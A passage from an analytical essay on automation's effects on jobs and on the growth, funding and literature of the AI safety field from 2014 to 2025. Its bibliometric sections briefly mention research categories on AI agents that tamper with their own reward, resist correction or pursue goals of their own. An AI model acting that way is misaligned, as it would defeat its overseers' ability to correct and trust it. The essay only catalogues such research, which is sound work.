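Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability of automation was above 70 percent. Those occupations employed 47 percent of American workers, or about 65 million people. They included most jobs in transport, office administration and factory production, as well as cashiers and telemarketers. Well-paid and highly educated workers were mostly at low risk.

To check the classifier, they trained it on a random half of the 70 occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled 1 and one labelled 0, it ranked them correctly about 89 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the group labelled the jobs consistently, but not that the labels were right, because the test treated those same labels as the correct answers.

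Frey and Osborne wrote that they had not tried to estimate how many jobs would disappear, which would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance, but many readers took the 47 percent as a forecast of unemployment. They left out any new jobs the technology might create, and they were vague about timing ("perhaps a decade or two").

### Why another method gave 9 percent

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title often do quite different tasks. They used a survey in which workers in 21 countries described their own tasks. They matched the American respondents to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, estimated how those probabilities varied with people's tasks, education and other characteristics, and used the results to predict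 a probability for each worker. With the same 70 percent cutoff, only 9 percent of American workers were at high risk. The average across the 21 countries was also 9 percent, with a low of 6 percent in Korea and a high of 12 percent in Austria.

The two methods give different results for bookkeepers. Frey and Osborne gave the occupation a 98 percent probability of automation, so if a town has 100 bookkeepers, their method counts all 100 as high-risk. But Arntz and her colleagues found that only 24 percent of bookkeepers do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact, both of which are hard to automate. If those 24 keep their score of 98 percent and the other 76 get 65 percent, only 24 of the 100 are above the high-risk cutoff. The count also falls for shop assistants, whom Frey and Osborne put at 92 percent, because only 4 percent of them work without such contact.

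The example also shows how much the number of people at high risk depends on the cutoff. The average score of the 100 bookkeepers falls by about a quarter, from 98 to 73 percent, but the number at high risk falls by about three quarters. Part of the gap between 47 and 9 percent may also come from the statistical method, since predictions of this kind tend to bunch towards the middle, leaving fewer people at the extremes. Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's scores, so they had no new evidence about what machines could do. A later OECD study of 32 countries put 14 percent of jobs at high risk and another 32 percent at somewhat lower risk, according to a summary in the Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018).

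The disagreement is largely about what happens when a machine can do most of a job but not all of it. Arntz and her colleagues expected workers to switch to the remaining tasks, as they had often done when adjusting to earlier computers. But if software does half the work of ten bookkeepers, their employer might keep all ten and take on more clients, or keep five. Neither method can predict which, because that depends on how much more bookkeeping people will buy when it gets cheaper.

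### What industrial robots did

Economists could also measure the effects of earlier machines. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) compared local labour markets across the United States from 1990 to 2007. If robots reduce employment, it should have fallen more in areas where many people worked in industries that were adopting robots quickly, such as car making. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25 to 0.5 percent. Before 1990, the areas that later had the most exposure to robots had followed similar trends to the others, which makes it less likely that they were already in decline.

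The final version of the study, published in 2020, estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.42 percent. MIT News reported that each robot had replaced about 3.3 workers nationally. This matches the employment estimate if roughly 60 percent of adults work, because a thousand workers then correspond to about 1,670 adults, and 0.2 percent of 1,670 is 3.3. According to MIT Sloan, the total came to about 400,000 jobs. Losses were larger in the areas where the robots were used, and NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017) reports the earlier version's estimate of 5.6 workers per robot in the local area.

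This is much better evidence of harm than a forecast, but it concerns factory robots that weld and lift, few of which used machine learning. The total is also small for such a large economy. Still, the evidence shows that new jobs elsewhere did not fully make up for those lost to robots, at least over those 17 years.

### The White House report

On 20 December 2016, a month before President Obama left office, the Executive Office of the President published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, a sequel to its October report on AI in general. It quotes both estimates of the share of jobs at risk, 9 percent and 47 percent, and does not choose between them. For comparison, it says that shrinking and closing businesses destroy about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, while other businesses create slightly more. Even if 47 percent of jobs were lost, spreading the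 losses evenly over ten years would mean losing a little over 1 percent every three months. But the losses might come quickly or fall on a few occupations, and people who lose their jobs often do not recover. Ten years or more after a plant closes, its former workers still earn at least 10 percent less than before.

The President's economists also sorted Frey and Osborne's results by pay and found that 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour were at high risk, compared with 4 percent of those paying over $40. They made their own estimate for driving jobs, using much the same method as Arntz and her colleagues. Driverless vehicles might replace 80 to 100 percent of heavy truck drivers but only 30 to 40 percent of school bus drivers, who also have to look after the children. The economists estimated that the technology threatened or would greatly change 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs in total,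 possibly over decades.

The report mostly recommends education, retraining and stronger unemployment insurance, and says that most of its recommendations would be worthwhile even without AI. So by the end of 2016, the US government's official view was that it should prepare for AI to cause job losses. The report's covering letter calls it unlikely that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years.

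### How the subject reached AI researchers

Research on job losses and research on superintelligence were more closely connected in Oxford than in Washington. Frey and Osborne thanked Bostrom, Sandberg, Armstrong and Dewey for their suggestions and cited FHI's work on how badly people predict progress in AI. FHI listed their paper on its website, and *Research Priorities* cited it under its economics heading. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who had co-written two well-known books on automation, joined FLI's scientific advisory board.

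Several prominent AI researchers brought up jobs to argue that people were worrying about the wrong thing. In 2015 Andrew Ng said the effect of machines on labour was worth discussing, unlike evil robots. In June 2017 Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who had run Google's business in China, published an essay in *The New York Times* under the headline "The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence", in which he identified that threat as unemployment. Moshe Vardi of Rice University contrasted the two concerns less sharply. In February 2016 he told a scientific meeting that machines might soon outperform people at almost any task, and asked what people would then do.

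These statements probably did more than the economics to make job losses a standard item on lists of AI risks, because they came from people who built the technology. They are weaker evidence about employment, since people who know how to train a network don't necessarily know how fast companies will adopt it or what displaced workers will do next. For example, Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ radiologists ten years later.

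Donors who cared about advanced AI paid for some of the work on jobs. FLI's first grant programme supported Michael Webb's economics project, Vardi's project on the future of work, and Katja Grace's research on AI forecasts. In 2017 Grace and several colleagues published a survey of 352 machine learning researchers. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. But when Grace's team asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, the answer was about 120 years. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two answers should have been close. The researchers' opinions about jobs were evidently not very firm and depended heavily on the wording of the question.

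### Did it draw anyone away from technical safety?

Research on job losses seems not to have drawn anyone of note away from work on long-term risk. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn were labour market researchers commissioned by the OECD. Acemoglu and Restrepo published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, and Frey and Osborne published the final version of their paper in a journal on technological forecasting. The work required payroll records, surveys and census data, and a mathematician at MIRI would have had little to offer. These economists would most likely have studied robots or trade even if nobody had ever written about superintelligence.

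Counting unemployment as a risk of AI mainly changed how people described the research. Control of advanced systems became a smaller share of what was called research on AI's risks, even if the same people were still working on it. Economics projects in FLI's competition did use money that could have gone to technical ones, but they received only a few of the 37 grants, and Open Philanthropy had contributed money so that good proposals would not go unfunded.

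### The forecasts and the evidence of 2026

The best-known evidence on AI itself is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over, and divided them into five groups. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89/1.10 = 0.81).

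A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. It came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs, and experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Some of the difference between occupations also began before ChatGPT. In January, Iscenko and Millet (2026) responded to an earlier version of the study, calling its diagnosis flawed. A common alternative explanation is that higher interest rates slowed hiring from 2022, but the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked. It is also concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace work instead of assisting with it, which interest rates would not explain. AI is probably responsible for some of the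 gap, though nobody can yet say how much.

French data show a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen most in the occupations most exposed to AI. Among people aged 21 to 29, it fell 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. For software developers of that age, it fell 42 percent. However, fewer young people were leaving permanent jobs as well. Total employment at about 600 firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms, according to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Bergeaud's team did not measure how heavily firms used AI until early 2026,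 well after hiring had begun to diverge, so they could not tell whether AI was the cause.

In Canada, by contrast, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in jobs where AI might replace workers, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). One would expect the opposite if AI were the main cause. Tahsin Mehdi, who worked on the Statistics Canada study, pointed to tariffs, immigration and over-hiring of programmers during the pandemic. The Bank of Canada did find that unemployed people were having more trouble getting jobs highly exposed to AI, but it measured from 2019, so some of that trouble may have started before ChatGPT.

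None of this refutes the 47 percent, which estimated what machines could do, not how many people would lose their jobs. Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations can be tested, though, and it was only partly right. They were right to expect trouble for clerical work, since bookkeepers and secretaries are among the exposed occupations in France. But they expected low-paid and less educated workers to be hit first, and language models became good at writing code and text years before robots could clean a house. Their classifier gave developers of application software a 4 percent chance of automation, because the job requires originality, and software developers are now one of the clearest cases of falling recruitment.

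## Who joined the field between 2014 and 2020, and who paid them?

Most of the people who joined AI safety between 2014 and 2020 were machine learning researchers at universities and companies. Perhaps a few dozen had joined by the end of 2016. Elon Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid for much of the early growth, and Open Philanthropy became the largest donor soon afterwards. Google and OpenAI paid their own safety researchers.

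### From $1.75 million to $6.6 million

In AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar added up spending on AI safety since 2014. He counted only organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, and tried to record money in the year it was spent rather than the year a donor announced it.

| Spending in millions of dollars | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
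|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| FHI | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.20 |
| Company laboratories | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Everyone else, mostly on FLI grants | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

In 2014 the two institutes did almost all the work. Spending nearly doubled in 2015, when MIRI grew and companies began to take part, and doubled again in 2016, when FLI's grants reached the universities. Farquhar assumed that the grant holders spent nothing in 2015 and 37 percent of their money in 2016, so the timing of this growth is approximate. He forecast spending of $10.5 million for 2017 but called that a very loose guess.

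According to Farquhar, more than 50 organisations had safety programmes by 2016. The budget data behind his totals list 45 programmes, most of them single university projects that spent less than $100,000 that year. MIRI still had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows at the end of 2016. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers, most of whom had only just arrived, and OpenAI and Google Brain probably had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 each. Together, these four main groups had 11 to 14 researchers.

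Companies did not publish what they spent on safety, so Farquhar estimated how much time their researchers gave to it and assumed $300,000 a year for each full-time person, including overheads and computing. The $1.6 million for companies in 2016 therefore represents only about five people, yet it makes up a third of the field's growth since 2014.

Some of those people were not new to the field either, because several leading researchers had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from MIRI, FHI and FLI. If a researcher who costs a non-profit $50,000 a year takes a job at a company, recorded spending rises by $250,000, although the same person may be doing the same research. Farquhar thought such a move could raise someone's recorded cost about tenfold. That must be an extreme case, since MIRI's whole budget was $250,000 for each of its research fellows. He also allowed that a researcher might achieve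 ten times more at DeepMind than elsewhere, so the higher figure might not be misleading, but he had no evidence on this.

Farquhar left out anyone who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons, and everyone who worked on near-term policy. This was sensible for a survey of how one community spent its money, but it meant that one researcher could be counted while another doing the same research was not. The data include a Carnegie Mellon University project on faster verification of AI-controlled physical systems because FLI paid for it, but would have excluded a similar project with a government grant. Some of the growth in 2016 therefore came from professors finding a new funder for work they already knew how to do.

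### Open Philanthropy's money

Open Philanthropy gave $1.2 million to AI safety in 2015, all of it through FLI's competition. It awarded about $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. Most of that increase came from a single $30 million grant to OpenAI. The other 2017 grants came to about $13 million, twice the 2016 total.

The OpenAI grant was also unusual because it gave the whole laboratory general support for three years, and most of OpenAI's staff worked on making AI more capable. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy said it expected to do more good through this partnership than through the research the grant would fund. Counting the full $30 million as spending on safety research creates a false peak in 2017.

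Most of the 2016 money went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell opened at the University of California, Berkeley, that August. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists it among the new groups that AI researchers set up to study the effects of their work, along with the AI Now Institute, which opened in November 2017. Open Philanthropy promised the Berkeley center $5.6 million over several years. According to Farquhar's budget data, the center spent only $50,000 in 2016 and was forecast to spend $500,000 in 2017, because professors had to recruit people before they could use the money. The center helped the field recruit because doctoral students could now work on long-term technical safety in a leading computer science department, with a supervisor whom the rest of the field respected.

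From 2018 Open Philanthropy also funded doctoral students directly. It chose seven fellows that year, eight in 2019 and ten in 2020, and gave them considerable freedom over what they studied. Among the 2019 fellows, Andrew Ilyas studied adversarial examples at MIT, and Lydia Liu studied fairness at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy was worried about advanced AI, but it was therefore also supporting people in neighbouring fields, who would probably have done similar research anyway.

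MIRI had a harder time convincing the same donor. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016, although the donor and several of its technical advisers had strong reservations about MIRI's research. It gave more in 2017. By then, machine learning researchers were helping to decide which safety work deserved money, whereas a few years earlier MIRI had mostly needed to persuade individual supporters who already cared about superintelligence.

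Farquhar had warned that funding might drop sharply in 2018, when many of the first academic grants ended. FLI held a second competition that year, but it was much smaller than the first, with about $2 million for ten projects, and covered only the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work). Open Philanthropy made up the shortfall. In 2019 it also promised $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University that does little technical safety research.

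Donors in the effective altruism movement spent roughly $40 million on AI safety in 2019. Toby Ord estimated 2020 spending on all work to reduce risks from AI at between $10 million and $50 million. The range is wide partly because nobody could say exactly which research counted. Even the lower figure is more than five times what Farquhar found for 2014. Much of the money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who financed Open Philanthropy.

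### From philosophers and mathematicians to machine learning researchers

In 2014 the field was split about evenly between FHI and MIRI. Most people at FHI worked on strategy and only a few on technical questions, while MIRI's mathematicians worked on idealised agents. Hardly anyone at the time trained neural networks, but by 2020 a typical newcomer did.

Part of the change came from researchers changing employers. Jan Leike left FHI for DeepMind in 2016, and Viktoriya Krakovna went there from FLI. Paul Christiano, who had held one of FLI's grants, joined OpenAI. They were already concerned about advanced AI, so the moves changed where and how they did their research more than why they did it. Companies could offer computing power, colleagues who built the most capable systems, and salaries that non-profits could seldom match.

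Others came for different reasons. Dario Amodei had become interested in safety through the failures of speech recognisers, and a student who read "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could find a thesis topic in it without having an opinion about extinction. In 2014, working on AI safety usually meant a job at a small institute that other researchers ridiculed. By 2017 it could mean a well-paid post at DeepMind and papers at NIPS. This made it harder to infer people's motives from their careers, since someone might take such a post because they worried about superintelligence, found the technical problems interesting, or wanted a good job.

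People who changed institutions also connected different parts of the field. Across 200 well-known safety papers from 2015 to 2025, less than a tenth of authors had published from more than one institution, but this group made up over 60 percent of the authors who most often linked other people.

The older mathematical work declined. In early 2017 Farquhar called MIRI's agenda the largest coherent research project in the field, and he wanted more professors to develop the agenda in "Concrete Problems". At the end of 2020 MIRI announced that the main research effort it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), this kind of theory fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025.

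AI safety was still a small part of machine learning. In early 2021, Andrus and colleagues described it as a young research community with workshops at the big conferences but no conference of its own.

### From a few dozen people to more than a thousand

By 2025 roughly 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, and another 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar tasks. These figures come from the staff pages and publications of about 120 organisations and mainly cover people working on risks from advanced AI. A similar count for 2022 found about 300 people in technical work and 100 in the other roles. Both counts probably miss many people at large companies who spend only part of their time on safety.

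Such counts are poor evidence about the early years. The 2025 count used each organisation's 2025 size for every year it had existed, which gave about 50 technical researchers for 2015. Someone who was active at the time remembered 30 at most. If that is right, the number of technical researchers grew about twentyfold in ten years.

The total is still small for an industry of this size. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, consistent with the lower counts, though she also relied on rough estimates of company staffing.

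In early 2017, Farquhar thought that slow hiring at the new academic centers might hold back the field's spending. In 2026, training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish, about twice the estimated workforce in 2025, and many programmes accepted fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Employers could not take on so many beginners because they had too few experienced researchers to supervise them.

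### What other machine learning researchers thought

Most machine learning researchers never joined the field, but many thought its work should get more priority. In May and June 2016, around the time "Concrete Problems" came out, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Forty-eight percent of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and 12 percent wanted it to give less.

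Grace and her co-authors also showed people an excerpt from an argument by Russell. He worried more that machines would be very good at achieving the wrong objective than that they would become conscious or malicious.

Seventy percent of respondents thought this was at least a moderately important problem, including 5 percent who put it among the most important in the field. But 63 percent thought it was less valuable to work on at that time than other problems in AI, and only about 8 percent thought it was more valuable. This was consistent with their forecasts, since someone who thinks machines are 45 years away from outperforming people at every task can accept Russell's argument and still think work on the problem can wait.

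The 48 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how many researchers might have changed subject. Of the researchers invited to take the survey, 21 percent responded, and they had slightly shorter careers and fewer citations than those who did not. Grace's team did not mention the survey's topic in the invitation, which reduces the chance that people worried about AI were more likely to reply.

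Three years later, a much higher proportion wanted more safety research. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) reported that 68 percent of the 524 authors they surveyed from the same two conferences in autumn 2019 wanted more. However, they had defined safety broadly, and they cautioned that the difference in wording might explain some of the increase.

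Other answers in that survey suggest that researchers who wanted more "AI safety" in 2019 could easily have been thinking of problems such as unsafe driverless cars. Respondents rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage various problems over the next ten years. They gave the highest ratings to biased decisions in criminal justice, unsafe driverless cars, failures of critical AI systems, loss of data privacy and mass surveillance. Researchers rated value alignment as less important than the American public did, although the survey's description of it included AI that was safe and trustworthy. They rated unemployment and biased hiring somewhat lower than most of the other problems.

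Wording can't explain the whole increase. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a later and larger survey by Grace and others, gave some respondents the definition of safety research from earlier surveys and others a new one. The two groups gave almost the same answers, and 70 percent of the 1,329 respondents wanted more safety research, a figure that had hardly changed since 2022. Opinion had probably shifted well before 2022, and the release of ChatGPT at the end of that year added little. Respondents were also comparing with the current amount of safety research each time, so by 2023 most of them wanted more than an amount that had already grown many times over.

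### The culture of the safety community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying the people at the center of the field in 2022. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) describes them as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The community had grown out of overlapping circles interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future.

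Ahmed's team looked at four activities that held the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They describe a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group and reads *Superintelligence*. Discussions on the forums persuade the student to choose a career in reducing risks from AI. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety research on the same forums in the evenings. Each step makes the next easier, and members end up in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they spread the community's ideas.

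In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that members of the AI safety community had mainly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, though some came from philosophy and physics. The community wasn't very big in 2022, but philanthropies and technology billionaires funded it well, and many people also worked unpaid. Members felt the work was so urgent that they posted research on web forums without peer review, and others built on it immediately.

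This culture has disadvantages as well as advantages. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed's study to warn about monoculture, because people in a close network who rely on trust and reputation may all make the same mistake. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's problems when they built their own institutions, but may also have lost some of its strengths. Peer review is a less convincing example of those strengths than it seems, since machine learning researchers in general post their papers before review, and reviewers have let through dozens of broken defences against adversarial examples. Dependence on a few donors seems more serious, because a newcomer may seldom meet a well-informed sceptic if the same foundations pay for the research, the career advice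 and the prizes.

Ahmed's group chose its subjects by starting from the FTX Future Fund, which limits how far these findings apply. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed this foundation in 2022, and it collapsed with his company the same year. The fund deliberately supported people who shared its outlook. The study therefore describes the circles around effective altruism after 2020 well, but it is weaker evidence about the engineers and professors who had come to AI safety through reliability or robustness in 2016.

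### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often safety researchers work with people in AI ethics. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. The search returned many irrelevant papers, so they used a language model to check each result, which left 6,442. They labelled a paper "pure safety" if it contained only safety terms, "pure ethics" if only ethics terms, and "mixed" if both. Their safety terms included "power-seeking", "interpretability" and "testing", so the scope was much wider than Farquhar's.

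They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. Their main result is that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community. Their figures imply that about 46.9 percent of collaborations were between two safety researchers, 36.2 percent between two ethics researchers and 16.9 percent between one of each. If people had picked co-authors without regard to field, only about half of collaborations would have stayed within one community.

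The separation may be less complete than 83.1 percent suggests. Roytburg and Miller labelled 51 percent of the authors in the network as mixed because they had used terms from both lists. The published percentages fit together exactly if every collaboration belongs to one of the three kinds above, with no separate category for mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have either left mixed authors out of the calculation or assigned each of them to one side.

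Roytburg and Miller also state that 5 percent of papers account for over 85 percent of the links between the communities, but their detailed results are about authors, not papers. They looked at the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers to ethics researchers they had never worked with. The best-connected 5 percent of authors appear on 88.1 percent of these chains. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. A few prolific people connect almost everybody in a network like this, so the concentration is weak evidence about the divide between safety and ethics.

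The length of the chains is also hard to interpret. A chain of five steps or fewer joined 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent after random shuffling. The share was even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15 percent, probably because people in ethics work in many small, scattered groups.

None of this can show when the divide began. Roytburg and Miller call it a schism, which suggests that the two communities were once united, but their dataset has no papers from before 2020, and they combined all six years into one network. Only 510 of the papers are from 2020, while about two thirds are from 2023 or later, when language models had already drawn many new people into both subjects. By 2020, fairness researchers had been holding their own meetings for more than five years, and safety researchers had been working at FHI and MIRI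 for even longer.

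## Did long-term technical safety become less neglected?

Long-term technical safety, the effort to keep future advanced AI under control, became less neglected in absolute terms between 2014 and 2020, because more people worked on it and donors and companies spent more on it. It is uncertain whether its share of AI research rose, because AI research grew more than fourfold over the same period. Its share of the work people called "AI safety" almost certainly fell. From about 2023, research on the safety of highly capable systems grew far faster than AI research overall, though much of it had little to do with the problems that had worried FHI and MIRI.

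### What each explanation predicts

As AI safety became respectable, researchers may have moved from long-term problems to near-term ones. People may instead have started using the word "safety" for research that was going on anyway. Or separate fields may have grown at the same time, each for its own reasons.

To see how the predictions differ, suppose that initially 10 people work on long-term safety and 100 on near-term problems such as robustness, and that only the 10 call their work "safety". Any of the 10 who change subject keep using the word.

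| | Long-term researchers | Near-term researchers | Researchers whose work people call "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| If researchers change subject | 5 | 105 | 10 |
| If the word widens | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| If the fields grow side by side | 30 | 500 | 30 |

If researchers switched from long-term problems to other topics, long-term work should have shrunk. If "safety" came to cover more kinds of research, the amount of "safety" research should have jumped while long-term work stayed flat. If the fields grew side by side, long-term work should have grown too, but at a different rate. More than one of these changes can happen at once. If the fields grew as in the bottom row and "safety" also came to cover more research, people would count 530 safety researchers, only 30 of them working on long-term problems.

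A falling share of researchers doesn't show whether long-term safety became more neglected, because the share can fall even as the number of long-term researchers grows. In a hypothetical field with 10 long-term researchers and 100 others, the long-term share is about 9 percent. It falls to about 5 percent if half of the long-term researchers leave, and to about 6 percent if their number triples while the number of others grows fivefold. Absolute numbers are a better test, but getting them requires deciding which papers to count.

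### Keyword searches up to 2019

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted papers published from 1985 to 2019 in eleven areas. They wrote search terms for each area and adjusted them on Scopus, a large database of academic publications, until about 90 percent of sampled results were relevant. They then ran the same searches on Web of Science and Google Scholar.

Research activity rose markedly from 2015, with interpretability contributing most to the growth. Adversarial robustness and AI ethics also grew strongly, while fairness and privacy grew only slightly. Value alignment grew fast from almost nothing. Juric and colleagues associated two other topics with long-term goals: reward hacking and interruptibility (building systems that let people switch them off). Both were just emerging and attracted little attention.

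These results depend heavily on the search terms, but at first sight the fields seem to have grown side by side. Long-term topics did not shrink, and the bigger near-term topics grew for separate reasons, which Juric and colleagues say were mainly applications in areas such as transport, medicine and robotics.

| Topic | Words a paper had to contain |
|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | "adversarial examples" |
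| Interpretability | "interpretable" or "interpretability", together with "artificial intelligence" |
| Fairness | "AI" or "algorithmic", together with "bias", "fairness" or "discrimination", and also "ethics" |
| Value alignment | "value alignment" or "alignment problem", together with "artificial" and "ethics" |
| Interruptibility | "interruptibility" or "corrigibility", together with "AI" and "risk" |

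The search for adversarial examples counted any paper that used the field's standard phrase. The fairness search counted papers only if they also contained the word "ethics", which a mathematical paper on error rates might never use. This probably explains why fairness research seemed to grow so little in the years when its researchers founded their own conference. The value alignment search also required the word "ethics", so it would have missed much of the technical work at OpenAI and DeepMind.

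The search for AI ethics papers had the opposite problem. It included any paper containing "superintelligence" and "risk", or "existential risk" and "AI". A paper in the tradition of Bostrom's book therefore counted toward the growth of AI ethics, and a reader could easily mistake it for a paper about present-day harms.

The interpretability figures probably include a lot of ordinary applied research. The technical papers appeared most often in *Expert Systems with Applications*, an engineering journal, and 929 papers in the collection had "fuzzy systems" as a keyword. Fuzzy systems are an older technique based on rules that a person can read, so their designers could call them interpretable without thinking about safety.

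Keyword searches of academic databases also miss research that was never formally published. Juric and colleagues pointed out that a lot of interesting safety research appeared only on blogs and in their comments, and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work. They suspected that similar decisions elsewhere were hiding research on interruptibility and reward hacking. The searches therefore undercount long-term safety research more than they undercount, for example, work on adversarial robustness, whose researchers wanted to publish at conferences.

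### What a broad definition includes

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) read the papers instead of relying on keywords alone. In November 2023 they searched two databases for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers found by following citations from eleven influential works, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which brought the total to 2,783. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, were too specific to one application, or did not give the need for safe AI as a motive, which left 383.

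They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data or corrupted images. The second largest was about a lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing inside a model, and the third was about badly specified systems. The smallest group was about undesirable behaviour. It includes papers on agents that tamper with their own reward or resist correction, and the few papers that discuss superintelligence and extinction directly. The number of papers had been growing since 2016.

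Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research is much broader than preventing existential risk, and that it continues a long tradition of engineering for safety in aviation, medicine and other industries. They worry that equating safety with preventing extinction alienates people who care about safety but doubt the risk of extinction. Their conclusion about the breadth of the field is well supported as a description of peer-reviewed research, but their method made it likely. Searching for "robust" brings in papers about noisy data, and the search left out forum posts and most preprints, where people discussed superintelligence most. They acknowledge the second point.

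Their smallest category also understates the long-term share, because they put some long-term concerns in other categories. For example, they put agents whose goals conflict with human preferences under "lack of control enforcement", along with mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a model that pursues its own goals.

An even broader count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of the Georgetown policy institute that Open Philanthropy had helped to found. ETO wrote its own definition of AI safety research because no accepted one existed, according to its *How we define AI safety tools*. Its staff labelled articles by hand to test the definition, and a model then applied it to a very large collection of research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, including clusters on algorithmic fairness,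 explainable machine learning and gender bias. Its update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counts about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, with roughly four times as many in 2023 as in 2018. Both put safety at about 2 percent of all AI research.

FHI and MIRI together could not have written a noticeable fraction of the 45,000 articles. Most of the authors were working on subjects that were growing for independent reasons, and the observatory's definition grouped those subjects under one label.

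### Counting papers by motive

In their *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel tried to count only research connected with long-term risk. They collected work on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and excluded any paper that researchers would probably have written even if nobody had worried about such systems. This rule excluded most work on adversarial examples.

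They asked 17 organisations to list their work since 2016 and found about 360 papers on technical questions, policy and forecasting. They also collected work from elsewhere, but less thoroughly. Their counts of technical papers show conflicting trends over the last two years.

| Technical papers on the safety of transformative AI | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| From the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 |
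| From all organisations | 92 | 82 |
| With blog and forum posts included | 125 | 161 |

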